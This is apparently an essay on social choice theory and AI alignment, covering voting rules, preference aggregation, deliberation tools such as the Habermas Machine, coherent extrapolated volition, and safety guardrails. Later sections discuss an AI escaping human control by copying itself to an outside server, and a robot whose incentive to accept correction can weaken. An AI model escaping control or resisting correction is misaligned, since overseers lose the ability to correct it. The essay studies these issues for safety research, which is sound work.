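*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) cites Ingham's view that Arrow's theorem threatens populist accounts of democratic legitimacy even if cycles never occur. Voting rules can produce different winners without a cycle, as they do for the 55 people. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright had the most first choices, Bob Kiss won under the single transferable vote, and Andy Montroll would have beaten either of them head to head. In Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, Nick Begich would have beaten each of his rivals head to head but was the first candidate eliminated.

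How often the winner changes with the rule depends on which rules we compare. In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, 93.4% of Borda winners were also head-to-head winners. But the head-to-head winner came first in the actual election only 61% to 82% of the time, depending on the electoral system. In the Netherlands in 2010, D66 was the head-to-head winner but came sixth, with 7% of the vote. So if plurality is left out, the rules usually agree in real elections, at least on the winner.

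Agreement between rules is weaker evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter when the rules are similar. Todd and Volić ran four rules on the 16 elections in their data in which no candidate beat every other candidate head-to-head. Three were well-known rules designed to resolve cycles using the margins of head-to-head contests, and they agreed every time apart from ties. The fourth, Todd and Volić's own rule, uses more of the results and picked the same winner as the other three in only six of the 16. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race, for example, Yusra Arab lost to Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 15 votes, Worlobah lost to Cam Gordon by 73, and Gordon lost to Arab by 225. The three similar rules chose Worlobah and the new one chose Arab.

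### Elections among predicted votes

A system that can predict people's rankings can hold an election without asking anybody to vote. The best-known proposal comes from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. About 1.3 million people had made 18.3 million choices between pairs of outcomes. The method has four steps:

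1. Ask each person to compare pairs of outcomes, described by features such as the number, age and species of the victims.
2. Use her answers to estimate how much weight she gives each feature, which yields a prediction for any other pair.
3. Average everybody's weights to get one summary model of the population.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

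Step 4 requires a voting rule, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that which rule is chosen hardly matters here. Their proof relies on a condition called **swap-dominance**. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. For E to swap-dominate D, for example, at least as many people must submit E B D C A as D B E C A, and the same must hold for every other such pair of rankings.

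If one option, *a*, swap-dominates all the others, it wins or ties for first under any rule that treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up people's rankings. Suppose instead that another option, *b*, won and *a* didn't. We could then raise *b* and lower *a* in some of the rankings until the profile matched the original with *a* and *b* exchanged. These changes only help *b*, so *a* would still lose. But *a* and *b* have traded places, so a rule that treats options alike should now make *a* win, which is a contradiction. Plurality, Borda, Copeland, maximin and Bucklin all satisfy both conditions.

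In the summary model, each simulated voter's utility for an outcome is that outcome's average utility plus random noise, which has the same bell-shaped distribution for every outcome. The outcome with the highest average therefore always swap-dominates the rest. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that in this model, removing losing options never changes the Borda or Copeland winner.

None of this holds for the 55 people. No policy in their table swap-dominates any other, and removing C changes the Borda winner. The rules agree in the driverless-car system because of the summary model, which treats people's disagreement as scatter around one set of averages. A test of how much the rule matters should therefore use the individual models from step 2, because after step 3 the rules will agree whatever people's preferences are.

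Averaging can also give a minority less than proportional influence, a concern raised in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Suppose 75% of people care only about the number of victims, and 25% care only about the victims' ages. The averaged model gives the number of victims three times as much weight as age. If dilemmas are spread evenly over all combinations of the two features, the model's choice matches the minority's in about 20% of the cases where the groups disagree. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each case would raise that to 25%. If the two groups had exactly opposite preferences, the averaged model's choice would never match the minority's.

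The data are also limited because each person made only about 14 comparisons, too few to estimate many of that person's weights accurately, though the errors partly cancel out when averaged over many people. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), one of the experiment's authors described its original purpose as purely descriptive. Anyone who uses it to decide whom a car should spare must also assume that the views of people who visited a website should settle the question.

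WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed with the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue, keeps a separate model for each participant. Donors, volunteers and others involved with the charity compared possible recipients of donated food that differed in features such as poverty, distance and how recently they had received a donation. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings into recommendations for the charity's staff. Because the system keeps the individual rankings, one could also combine them with the Copeland or Kemeny rule and check whether the recommendations change. The data come from just 19 participants, who answered 45 questions each, so we can't infer much about anyone else from them.

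### How much the choice of objective can cost

Counting how often rules disagree doesn't show how much the disagreements matter. In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several social objectives using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and Moral Machine dilemmas. They estimated each person's utility function from that person's choices, then measured how much better off the person would be under a system than if a coin toss decided between the two options.

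One system maximises total utility, and another lets a randomly chosen person decide each question. The last column gives the share of the achievable total utility that the second loses. The margin is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity.

| Decision | Average majority margin | Accuracy in predicting a person's other choices | Loss from letting a random person decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
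| Chatbot responses | 0.60 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The choice of objective matters more when people disagree more. These losses are also relevant to ordinary chatbot training. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that training on pooled, anonymous comparisons has the same average effect on each person's welfare as copying a randomly chosen rater on each question. This assumes the system picks each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would, instead of always giving the higher-scoring one. If raters are also perfectly consistent and answer equally often, the last column gives the loss from standard training.

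The Moral Machine figure is probably too high, because errors in the individual models' predictions make people look more divided than they are. For those dilemmas, the predictions were worse, on a standard measure of error, than giving every option a 50% chance. All four figures rely on a common unit of utility, which the study gets from how consistently each person chooses.

With the chatbot data, every method without special protections left some of the 2,387 people worse off than a coin toss would have. Designers can prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for everybody, but raising that minimum lowers average welfare. They also have to choose what the minimum guarantees. It could be that nobody does worse than a coin toss, that nobody loses more than 5% of the most they could have gained, or that the worst-off person does as well as possible.

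### Whether humanity shares a floor

People who accept that humanity has no complete collective objective often believe that everyone still wants to avoid certain outcomes. Human extinction is the most plausible example. People can agree about extinction even if they disagree about most of morality. Such agreement is therefore compatible with Sornette and colleagues' argument that human morality is so varied and dependent on context that a universally moral AI is an ill-defined idea.

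Surveys give the claim some support. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that most respondents thought extinction would be bad and that we should try to prevent it, but fewer thought it was uniquely bad. Most saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people than between that catastrophe and one that kills everybody. The respondents were mainly American and British, so they don't represent humanity as a whole.

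If 99% of people worldwide put extinction last among several outcomes, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny will all put it last too, so this part of the ranking passes the test without unanimity. The size of the majority still needs checking, though. The same three rules put A last for the 55 people, but 18 of them think it is the best policy, so it would be wrong to call avoiding A a shared floor.

Other proposed floors have much less support in people's actual preferences. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI systems to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They acknowledge that this floor rules out many preferences people have, such as wanting help with bribery where bribes are normal. They defend it partly by appealing to people's aspirations and partly by arguing that societies do better with it. Those may be good reasons to adopt the floor, but somebody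 still has to choose it. Its parts can also conflict, as when the European "right to be forgotten" requires a system to leave out true information.

Even complete agreement about extinction would leave most decisions open, because real policies change its probability and have other effects too. Suppose Ana and Ben both consider extinction the worst outcome and score it 0, and both score life as it is now 100. A policy would reduce the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% but cost everyone 5% of their income. That loss would lower Ana's score for survival to 99.5 and Ben's to 98. The policy would therefore raise Ana's expected score from 98 to about 98.5 but lower Ben's from 98 to about 97. Ana would favor the policy and Ben would oppose it, although both would accept the lower risk if it were free.

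The floor would settle such cases if everyone thought that even the smallest reduction in the risk was worth any sacrifice, but hardly anyone lives as if they believed that. People accept small risks to their own lives and their children's for convenience, and governments spend most of their money on other things.

The shared floor rules out some policies. If one policy has a higher risk of extinction than another and no advantage for anybody, people who share the floor will reject it. They will probably also reject a policy that carries a large risk for a trivial benefit. But the disputes that an AI system would need a collective objective to settle are mostly about how much to give up to reduce the risk. Suppose Ben thinks everyone should give up 1% of their income, Carla 2% and Ana 9%. If each prefers amounts closer to their own, 2% beats any other amount in a majority vote, while averaging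 their answers gives 4%.

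## Whether discussion or reflection would produce agreement

Ana, Ben and Carla disagree about how much income everyone should give up for a lower risk of extinction, but all three see it as a choice between more and less. That shared view is enough to prevent majority preferences from forming a cycle. Some political theorists hope that discussion would create such a view where people lack one. Other writers go further and think that with enough reflection people would largely agree on what to choose.

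### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Preferences are single-peaked when the options fit on one line, as tax rates do, and everybody likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles when the number of people is odd.

If we line people up from left to right by their favourite options, the middle person's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. Against any option further right, it gets the votes of the middle person and everyone to her left, who are a majority. The same reasoning applies to options further left. If we remove the winner, the remaining options still lie on a line, so we can find the next winner in the same way and eventually get a full ranking.

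The cycle about the war arose because no such line fit Ana, Ben and Carla's rankings. Three options fit a line only if nobody ranks the middle one last, and each of their options was last for someone. Suppose a discussion convinces Ana that the options differ mainly in military effort, with continuing the war halfway between ending it and escalating it. She still wants to escalate, but now ranks continuing second and ending the war last. Continuing then beats both alternatives by two votes to one, although nobody has changed their favourite.

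The voting rules can still pick different winners when preferences are single-peaked. The five people who ranked blue, red and green all have single-peaked preferences along the line blue, red, green, yet blue wins its head-to-head contests and red wins the Borda count.

### What happened in deliberative polls

List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether discussion has this effect, using nine deliberative polls (*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, 2013). In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups, question panels of experts, and then answer the original questions again. Across the polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues.

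The rankings in a large group rarely all fit one line, so the study measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit the same line. For the 55 people, this share is 30 out of 55, or about 0.55, because the groups of 18, 10 and 2 all fit the line A, D, E, C, B.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies in Texas, sharing tax revenue around New Haven) | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 |
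| Moderate (broader goals for electricity in Texas) | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 |
| High (Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport) | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 |

The average rise across all 13 issues was 0.10. On the ten issues for which the researchers could measure knowledge, the rise was 0.15 among participants who ended up knowing more and 0.05 among the rest. An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that the discussions were responsible. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. In each group, most or all of the rise on tax revenue came around the time the group discussed it.

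People did not generally agree more about what to do. The study's index of agreement, the chance that two randomly drawn answers name the same favourite, rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by 0.05 on average. List and colleagues conclude that as people came to disagree more, they also agreed more about "what they are disagreeing about".

This helps majority rule, but it doesn't give humanity an objective. The head-to-head winner changed on eight of the 13 issues. In one Texas poll, 69% of those who gave a first choice favoured new wind and solar plants before the weekend. Afterwards, 29% did, and 51% favoured conserving energy. Anyone compiling people's preferences therefore has to decide whether to use their opinions from before or after discussion, and how much discussion is enough. There are good reasons to use informed opinions, but doing so is still a choice about how to measure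 what people want.

It is also unclear how far the result extends. The three prominent issues showed no overall gain, perhaps because people had already discussed them a great deal. To put humanity's possible futures on one line, people would have to agree on which difference between those futures matters most, and much of their disagreement is about that.

Discussion could even make a group's preferences less consistent. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated people who revise their rankings after hearing one another's. When these people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create inconsistencies in the group's preferences instead of removing them.

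### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known attempt to produce agreement with AI is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that agreement would emerge if rational people deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure for groups of about five people who never talk to one another directly:

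1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, a reward model that takes each person's opinion into account, predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks out the top drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule selects a winner.
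6. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, and the group ranks those too.
7. Finally, everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator. The mediator was a participant whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning. People preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. In three other sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time.

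The researchers also asked people their position on each issue before and after. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 3–2 scores 20 and a group split 4–1 scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, as it would if one group in five moved from 3–2 to 4–1. In the first set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

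Reading other people's views does not seem to explain the convergence. In 75 further groups, participants rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, and agreement did not change. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from having any mediator, rather than an AI one in particular.

### Whether the statement was found or made

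In two-thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had originally written. Someone who believes that humanity already has a collective objective could say that the system uncovered a view the group shared without knowing it.

The procedure contains several choices, though. The voting rule in steps 4 and 5 is the Schulze method, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* It selects the option that beats every other option head-to-head, if there is one. Otherwise it compares options through chains of head-to-head wins, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win. The designers wanted a rule under which near-identical drafts would not split the vote, a sensible aim when a language model writes the candidates. In an earlier version of the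 system, researchers instead tried several formulas for adding up predicted satisfaction, ranging from counting everyone equally to counting only the person who disagreed most. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that designers could adjust the rule, for instance to give minorities more weight.

The later steps increased the weight of minority opinions, though no one chose that weight. Where groups disagreed, minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. The higher weight may be fairer, since people in the minority had more to object to. But if the group had a view before the procedure began, it is hard to say which weight reflected it correctly.

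The drafts matter as well, because a statement that nobody writes can't win. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, compared ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement. Their platform gives each user an AI agent that interviews her and then takes part in discussions for her. Two AI judges assessed how well each statement represented the agents' users, compared with a statement that a language model had written in one step:

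| Method | Preferred to the one-step statement (judge 1, judge 2) | How specific it was, from 1 to 5 (judge 1, judge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank drafts, Schulze method | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Same drafts and rankings, Bradley–Terry scores | 57%, 88% | 2.3, 1.6 |
| One step, with an instruction to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| One step, standard instruction | (comparison) | 1.8, 1.4 |

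Adding an instruction to the prompt made a large difference here, much more than replacing the voting rule, which had little effect. The judges also disagreed completely about whether the specific statements represented people. The study covered only ten discussions and used AI agents and AI judges, so it doesn't show how people would have responded. It does suggest that anyone checking such a system should examine the drafting model's instructions at least as closely as the voting rule.

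The last column shows a more basic problem. The most representative method scored about 2 or lower, and a score of 2 means that a statement gives a direction without specifics. Low and colleagues say that a statement close to everybody's view tends towards general language, while one that names a deadline or a mechanism will lose some people. The Habermas Machine's designers warn that seeking approval from much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. They also note that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement. Ana, Ben and Carla could all sign a statement that humanity should make reasonable sacrifices to avoid extinction, and still want to give up 9%, 1% and 2% of everyone's income.

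*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, since he did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the optimisation target, the training data and the method of aggregation each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

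So the statement seems to be constructed, though people's opinions constrain it. How each person ranks the drafts is a fact, and once someone has chosen the drafts and the rule for picking a winner, the winner is also a fact, like an election result. But a group could endorse many different statements, and its members' opinions alone don't determine which one it will get.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

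A discussion lasts an hour or a weekend, and people may leave it still ignorant or swayed by whoever talked most. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, describe the ideal that deliberation is supposed to approach as the attitudes people would hold with unlimited information and reflection.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed building a powerful AI around a similar ideal. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together", and then act on these wishes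 where they cohere.

The inputs are therefore the extrapolated wishes of everyone alive, not their present preferences. Coherence means that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and others' don't strongly oppose them. Spread and muddle both weaken a wish. *Spread* means the extrapolation can't predict what the person would want. *Muddle* means she would contradict herself, for example by rejecting a banana if she got one and complaining if she didn't.

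Yudkowsky says that coherence is not a simple majority vote. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, muddled preference of 60%. If strengths add up, each member of the smaller group would have to care six times as much as each member of the larger one for the two preferences to cancel out. To compare those strengths, the AI would need to put different people's preferences on one scale, and greater knowledge and reflection don't provide one.

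The proposal does not assume that people would agree about everything. Where humanity's future wishes depend on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. It should require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky also considers a split in which 80% of people end up in one united camp and 20% in another, and calls it "a real possibility" that the 80% would vote to exclude the rest.

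He revised some of this within the same essay, moving the rules linking agreement to influence out of the AI's starting instructions because they might make it too hard for people to replace those instructions with better ones. The starting procedure, which he calls the *initial dynamic*, was meant to ask humanity what procedure it would want instead. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately, and that one of its main problems is that human values may not converge.

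### What the programmers still decide

Yudkowsky wanted to give the programmers as little influence as possible, but he is open about how much they keep, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers decide to start from the people alive today and to extrapolate them collectively, instead of giving each person a separate outcome. They define what it means to know more or to have grown up together. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

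The programmers also have to make the three decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum points out that they can't base these decisions on society's combined values, because the decisions determine what those values are. Yudkowsky answers that the first procedure only has to be good enough, because extrapolated humanity can use it to choose a better one.

That answer works if different starting points lead to the same result. It could fail for the 55 people, because five well-known rules each choose a different policy for them. Suppose they vote on which of the five rules to adopt, and each person judges a rule only by the policy it would choose. Their rankings of the rules then match their rankings of the policies, so whichever of the five rules they use for the vote selects itself. For example, a plurality vote selects plurality, and a Borda count selects the Borda count.

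More reflective people might judge rules by their fairness instead of their results, and might agree about fairness. Yudkowsky thinks different starting procedures could converge on much the same endpoint, but he allows that there may be several endpoints. He would then accept any of them that was a good place to live. This is reasonable for someone trying to avert a disaster, but it means giving up the claim that there is one collective objective to find.

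### Whether people would converge

The AI researcher Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people under ideal conditions would eventually agree on a single ethics through discussion. They consider the assumption doubtful and unnecessary, and want designers to treat lasting disagreement as normal and manage it. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that his proposal has the AI act only where people's wishes converge, so it doesn't depend on the axiom. The reply is fair, but the less people converge, the fewer questions the AI can answer, and the unanswered ones may include most of the trade-offs that a collective objective was meant to settle.

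Another objection is that even one person may have no single reflective view. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. For example, people rate a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the figures are equivalent. If Ana's considered view depends on the order in which she learns things, then "what she would want if she knew more" has several answers. Yudkowsky could treat this as spread and leave the question open, which again leaves the AI less to act on.

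People who believe in convergence can always say that those who still disagree haven't reflected enough, so the claim is testable only if it predicts a trend. Researchers could recruit groups in countries with very different views on growth and climate. They could give the groups the same facts in different orders, use different mediators, and ask everyone to choose between specific trade-offs before the discussions, afterwards and a year later. It would be evidence of a shared answer if the differences *between* groups kept shrinking as people learned more, whatever the order and the mediator. If each group united around a different ranking, or if the result depended on the order of the facts, that would count against convergence. Agreement within a group would show little either way, because people who talk to one another may simply conform.

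A test of whether discussion or reflection produces agreement would have to use real people as subjects. On the Habermolt platform, 36 of the 54 opinions that AI agents wrote for their users in one discussion began with the same phrase, although almost all the agents had substantial information about their users. If a world model simulated humanity's reflection, any agreement in the simulation might similarly come from the model.

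The evidence so far is mixed. In the deliberative polls that tested knowledge, scores rose by about 22 percentage points on average, yet across the 13 issues people's favourite options became slightly more varied. The Habermas Machine's researchers ran an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people, whose small groups discussed the same nine questions separately. On five questions there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups, but opinion on Brexit did not move. All the groups had the same AI mediator, which could have pushed them the same way, though the researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts.

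A shift in one direction doesn't always bring people closer to agreement, either. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, which left the assembly more united, but support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, so the assembly ended up almost evenly split.

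## Entering the result in a safety system built on a world model

Some designs for safety systems need only a description of an outcome to avoid and a prediction of how likely each action is to cause it. If that is enough, engineers could build a safe system without a full collective objective, even if people disagree about asylum or prisons. Somebody would still have to describe the outcome and say how much risk is acceptable.

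### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI is a design of this kind. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. It estimates how likely statements are to be true and is meant to have no aims of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. When another AI system proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action would cause harm, and a separate piece of code blocks the action if the chance is too high. Engineers call such a check a guardrail.

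*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data and weights them by plausibility. An inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of a possible answer to a question.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) rule out any training signal that rewards the predictor for what its answers bring about, even if the designers would welcome the result. So a collective objective can't go into the predictor's training, because it would give the predictor an incentive to influence the future. It could instead go into the definition of the harm that the guardrail looks for, or into the goal of the AI system whose actions the guardrail checks.

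The predictor treats people's preferences only as facts to explain. The design stores most text as a record that somebody said it, so "Red is the best color" becomes "a certain person said that red is the best color." It treats moral claims the same way. People disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false, but nobody doubts that "Ana said that torture is wrong" can be. The predictor could therefore learn that 28 of the 55 people prefer E to D without assigning any probability to E being better for the group.

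### The harm event and its thresholds

The guardrail needs a harm event, H, which is the outcome that the designers name as the one to avoid. Let Q be the predictor's probability, c the context, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail withholds an answer if

logit Q(H | c, release the answer) − logit Q(H | c, withhold it) ≥ α.

If α is 0.7, the guardrail withholds any answer that multiplies the odds of H by about two or more. An answer that raises the probability of H from 1% to 2% adds 0.703 to the log-odds, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04, so the guardrail allows it.

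Many small risks can add up, so the paper sets a second threshold, A_safe, for everything the system releases. Let P be the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign given the same data. A predictor counts as dangerous if

logit P(H | answer through the guardrail) − logit P(H | never answer) > A_safe.

Bengio and colleagues say that the designer must set A_safe on normative grounds. A lower value allows less risk, but more predictors then count as dangerous, which can make it harder to guarantee that training won't produce one. They describe this trade-off but don't resolve it.

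It takes the same approach to H. Choosing the event is a normative decision that "should be human-made", and the paper doesn't say which event is right. It adds that specifying harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Bengio and colleagues think an imperfect H is acceptable because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and the predictor isn't trained to bring H about or prevent it. That removes one danger, but the guardrail will still let through any harm that H leaves out.

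One example given of H is an AI system escaping human control, for instance by copying itself to an outside server. Hardly anyone would object to that choice. Another is a single actor gaining economic, computational or political resources beyond a specified threshold. People who disagree about how powerful governments or companies should be will want different thresholds. The safety theorem is meant for harms that require many coordinated errors, so it offers little assurance about a disputed policy that could cause harm through one bad answer.

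A yes-or-no event specifies much less than a collective objective, since it doesn't rank the outcomes it permits. If neither D nor E would cause H, the guardrail doesn't determine which is better. This is a large advantage for anyone who doubts that humanity has a complete ranking. But the rule compares every answer with withholding it, which treats withholding as the cautious option. The paper says that cases where abstaining carries its own risk need separate analysis. For example, if a city asks whether to evacuate before a storm, withholding an answer may be the most dangerous option.

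### Several readings of one rule

Designers might write H in ordinary language, such as "serious harm to a person", which has several possible meanings. The 2025 proposal deals with this in three steps:

1. Scientist AI generates plausible interpretations of the safety rule, with a probability for each.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation.
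3. If that probability is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the action.

This is more cautious than averaging over the interpretations. Suppose the system assigns a 90% probability to an interpretation in which harm means physical injury, and 10% to one in which it also includes losing a job. An action would certainly put people out of work but injure nobody. The average probability of a violation is 10%. The probability of violating at least one plausible interpretation is 100% if a 10% probability is enough to make an interpretation plausible, and zero if it isn't.

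In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the case for caution using the example of a committee. Its members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, and one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging their estimates of harm is like giving each member an equal vote, so the correct member may be outnumbered. If the committee instead adopts its highest estimate, the true risk can't exceed it.

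The paper turns this into a rule. The guardrail keeps a shortlist of theories that are probable enough compared with the leading ones, and rejects an action if

max P(H | action, theory) > C,

where the maximum is over the shortlist and C is the highest acceptable probability of harm. If the shortlist is inclusive enough, it will probably contain the true theory, provided that the system considered that theory in the first place. The disadvantage is overcaution. In a simulated gambling game that ended in an explosion if a payout was too large, guardrails with very inclusive shortlists rejected almost every action. They prevented most explosions, but the player won little.

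The committee argument works only because one of the members is right. If the members want different things, the highest estimate is not an upper limit on any true risk, and adopting it gives every member a veto.

### Specifications and bargaining

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) separates the world model from the safety requirements. A *safety specification* states a property that the AI system should have, and a *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system has it, assuming the world model is right. The separation makes it easier to tell which part of the system describes the world and which part expresses what somebody wants. The definition also allows a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them. A distribution suits one rule whose meaning is uncertain, but the definition would also let a designer use one for people who want different rules, with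 each rule's popularity as its probability.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification. It is the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In words, the condition is

P(someone in V suffers harm that she would have escaped had the AI done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

V is the set of people whose harm counts, so somebody must first decide who belongs in it and define harm. The word "someone" is also an aggregation rule, because harm to one person is enough to violate the condition. In a city of a million people, limiting each person's risk to 10⁻⁴ would allow up to 100 expected victims, whereas the condition as written requires the chance of even one victim to be below 10⁻⁴. That may be reasonable for deaths. But if "harm" meant being worse off by one's own preferences, the condition would give everybody a veto,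 and an AI system could do almost nothing that affected many people.

Dalrymple acknowledges that specifications may not reflect everyone they affect. The plan therefore includes a "sociotechnical gate", at which diverse groups would deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether each system goes ahead. In a later call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA offered £3.4 million of the programme's £59 million for this kind of work. It asked which voting methods or "quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle irreconcilable differences in people's goals and tolerance of risk, and then funded six teams. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists balancing competing preferences as an open topic in specifying safe systems.

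The best-known bargaining solution comes from the mathematician John Nash. It picks the option with the largest product of people's gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. Suppose Ana and Ben must agree on a specification:

| Specification | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Loose | 5 | 4 | **20** |

Doubling all of Ana's numbers doubles both products, so the loose specification still wins. The method therefore needs no common unit, which is an improvement on adding up utilities. But the result depends on what happens without a deal. If Ben would be 3 units better off in that case than the table assumes, his gains shrink to 5 under the strict specification and 1 under the loose one. The products become 10 and 5, so the strict specification wins.

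In a safety system, the obvious fallback is that the AI does nothing. This strengthens the bargaining position of anyone comfortable with things as they are. A healthy person can hold out for a very strict rule on AI-designed drugs, while someone who will die without a new drug can't. The mathematics doesn't determine whether doing nothing is a fair starting point.

### Assistance games with more than one person

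The computer scientist Stuart Russell favours machines that learn what people want instead of following a fixed specification. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out his three principles. The robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the standard version of this approach, called an assistance game, one robot and one human share a utility function that only the human knows.

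The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to Ana and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot lets Ana decide, she will allow the action only when it is good for her. This raises the expected value to 6, so the robot defers to her.

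Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot always stays under supervision if the human is rational. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. They also show that a person who must choose between options she finds incomparable will look irrational to the robot, because she may answer differently each time. Forcing people to answer could therefore weaken the robot's reason to defer to them.

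Now suppose the robot serves both Ana and Ben, and knows that an action would raise Ana's utility by 12 and lower Ben's by 10. If its objective is the sum, the action is worth 2. Asking Ben first would lead to a worse result by that measure, because he would switch the robot off and the sum would be 0. Ben's choice is sensible, but it looks like a mistake when judged by the sum. The same could happen with any individual overseer, since nobody's interests match the total. Better knowledge of Ana's and Ben's preferences makes this problem worse, because it removes the uncertainty that made the robot defer.

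A designer could make the robot uncertain about how much weight Ana and Ben should get. The robot would then have a reason to keep asking, but only if people's behaviour is evidence of the correct weights. That assumes, as the hidden-fact view does, that correct weights exist. If the weights are a choice, the robot needs a decision and a way to identify who is entitled to make it.

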